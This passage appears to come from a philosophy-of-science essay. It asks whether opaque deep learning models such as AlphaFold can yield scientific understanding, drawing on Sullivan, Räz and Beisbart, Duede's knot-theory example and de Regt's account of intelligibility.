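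They hope for mathematical guarantees that a network's error on new data will stay below some limit, and they say a network with such a guarantee would probably not rely much on misleading correlations. This seems too optimistic. The pressure-only model of the sealed vessel would satisfy any guarantee about data like the chemist's records, and would still fail when the chemist pumped in argon. A guarantee depends on assumptions about the data, and explaining a phenomenon often requires changing the conditions under which those assumptions hold.

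Sullivan could reply that reliance on the wrong features is just link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, means understanding the network itself. They conclude that link uncertainty can't be cleanly separated from a lack of understanding of the model, because removing that uncertainty usually teaches people something about the model, and understanding the model better can reduce it.

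AlphaFold is evidence for this. Its developers reported that accuracy drops substantially when the network has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work with. Biologists can use this fact about the network to judge which predictions to distrust. The developers found it by varying the input and comparing the output with measured structures, without tracing any computation through the weights. Räz and Beisbart are right that scientists need to know something about the model, but it doesn't have to be its internal mechanism.

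Looking inside a model might not show what it represents. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns that many attempts to interpret neural networks assume the networks represent more than anyone has established. Activity in AlphaFold that tracks the distance between two amino acids, for example, might play no part in its predictions.

### Suggestions that someone else proves

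Some scientists don't need the network to be right. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they support them. Opacity is a problem if the only support for a claim is that a network produced it, because nobody can examine the reasons for it. But scientists can use the output as a hint about which hypothesis to pursue and then establish the hypothesis by other means. Duede argues that the network's opacity then doesn't affect whether the final claim is justified.

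Duede's example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities, such as volume, and algebraic ones, such as the signature, which is a whole number. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but had no definite idea how. A team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed.

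The team then used gradients to see which quantities mattered most. Three stood out: a number $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of another number, $\mu$, all of which describe the geometry around the knot. From these the mathematicians formed a new quantity, the "natural slope",

$$\text{slope} = \operatorname{Re}(\lambda/\mu),$$

where $\operatorname{Re}$ means the real part, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature, with an error limited by the knot's volume. They later found knots that violate their first version and proved a corrected one. The proof doesn't mention the network, so it would stand even if the network had been badly flawed.

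Duede describes such networks as fully opaque, which isn't quite accurate in this case. The gradients are a post-hoc explanation, and without them the mathematicians would have known that a connection existed but not where to look for it. This partial interpretation helped a great deal with the discovery, although the network's opacity didn't affect the justification.

Duede's own example of work where opacity does matter is protein folding, because people treat the network's outputs as findings. Whether the outputs serve as findings depends on how a biologist uses them. Suppose a predicted structure suggests that a drug attaches to a protein at position 80. The biologist changes that amino acid, and the drug stops working. A control experiment confirms that the protein is otherwise intact. The conclusion then rests on the experiments, and the biologist used AlphaFold only to choose what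 to test. But DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and nobody can test them all. Anyone who treats an untested structure as fact has to rely on AlphaFold's track record.

Duede holds that a model's success on past cases typically falls short of the justification that most disciplines require. Yet scientists trust many instruments mainly because someone has calibrated them. AlphaFold outputs a confidence score for each part of a structure, and biologists can compare these scores with measurements. These comparisons give good support to a prediction about an ordinary protein, but much weaker support to one about an artificial protein unlike any that researchers have measured.

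### Seeing what follows without calculating

A scientist can have a model's calibration record and a protein's correct structure without understanding why the protein folds. The philosopher Henk de Regt gives an account of such understanding in the 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. As Räz and Beisbart summarize it, people understand a system when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and the explanation is consistent and agrees with the evidence. De Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

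For example, according to the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules, heating the sealed vessel makes the molecules move faster. They hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A chemist can see this without solving an equation. The theory also explains why pumping in argon at a constant temperature raises the pressure, since more molecules hit the walls.

De Regt's criterion differs from simulatability, which requires a person to work through the whole calculation. Nobody can work through a turbulent flow by hand, but an engineer can foresee from the Navier–Stokes equations that a thicker fluid will damp small eddies more quickly. The logistic map also does better on De Regt's criterion than on simulatability, since anyone who has seen that each step doubles an angle can foresee that small errors will grow.

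Intelligibility depends on the scientist's training, and it doesn't make a theory true. The spring law for a planet on a circular orbit is easy to reason with, but it fails when the orbit isn't a circle. An explanation therefore also has to agree with the evidence.

Biochemists have a rough theory of folding that meets the criterion. Oily amino acids avoid water, so they tend to collect in the middle of the protein. Replacing one of them with a charged amino acid will therefore often make the protein less stable. This theory is far too crude to give the position of every atom. AlphaFold gives the positions, but a biochemist who wants to know how a mutation would change its prediction usually has to run it.

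De Regt's criterion therefore matters most when someone uses a network in place of a theory. If AlphaFold itself is supposed to explain why proteins fold, it has to be intelligible, and at present it isn't. But the network can stay opaque if it only supplies a structure, which the biochemist then explains by oil, water and charge, because that explanation rests on an intelligible theory. Wetzel and colleagues similarly hold that a model's opacity doesn't in itself limit the understanding it can lead to, although they also say that scientists would still ask why even if an oracle gave them perfect predictions.

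### Words, facts and standards

Part of this dispute is about the word "understanding". Sullivan counts knowing how something could happen as understanding. Räz and Beisbart call this a weaker kind, and they grant that networks can provide weak kinds of understanding, for instance by revealing correlations or suggesting hypotheses. They object that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to *predict* disease, which is a discovery about prediction and not about disease. Beisbart later tried to resolve the controversy in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* by clearly defining explanatory understanding and then asking when networks provide it.

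A network can also be compared with different kinds of scientific model. Sullivan's comparison with Schelling's coins suggests that a network models a possible cause. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead discusses networks as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in observations but are not meant to give the mechanism behind it. Kepler's laws were phenomenological until Newton derived them. AlphaFold fits this description better than the comparison with Schelling, because it predicts a protein's structure using mutations in related proteins, and nobody proposes that those mutations play a part in the folding itself.

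Other disagreements are factual. Sullivan thinks knowledge of the training process and saliency maps tells people enough about how a network works, while Räz and Beisbart think it tells them very little. Researchers can test this by asking people who have only that knowledge to predict where a network will fail. For AlphaFold, they could collect newly designed proteins with no known relatives, ask experts with that knowledge which of AlphaFold's predictions will be wrong, and then measure the structures.

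The disagreement about AlphaFold's record is over how much evidence a discipline should demand. Two biologists may agree on every test result and on the meaning of every word, and still differ on whether an unmeasured structure belongs in a textbook. How much evidence to demand may reasonably depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong structure that only suggests an experiment wastes a few weeks of work, but one that other researchers build on as an established fact can mislead them for years.
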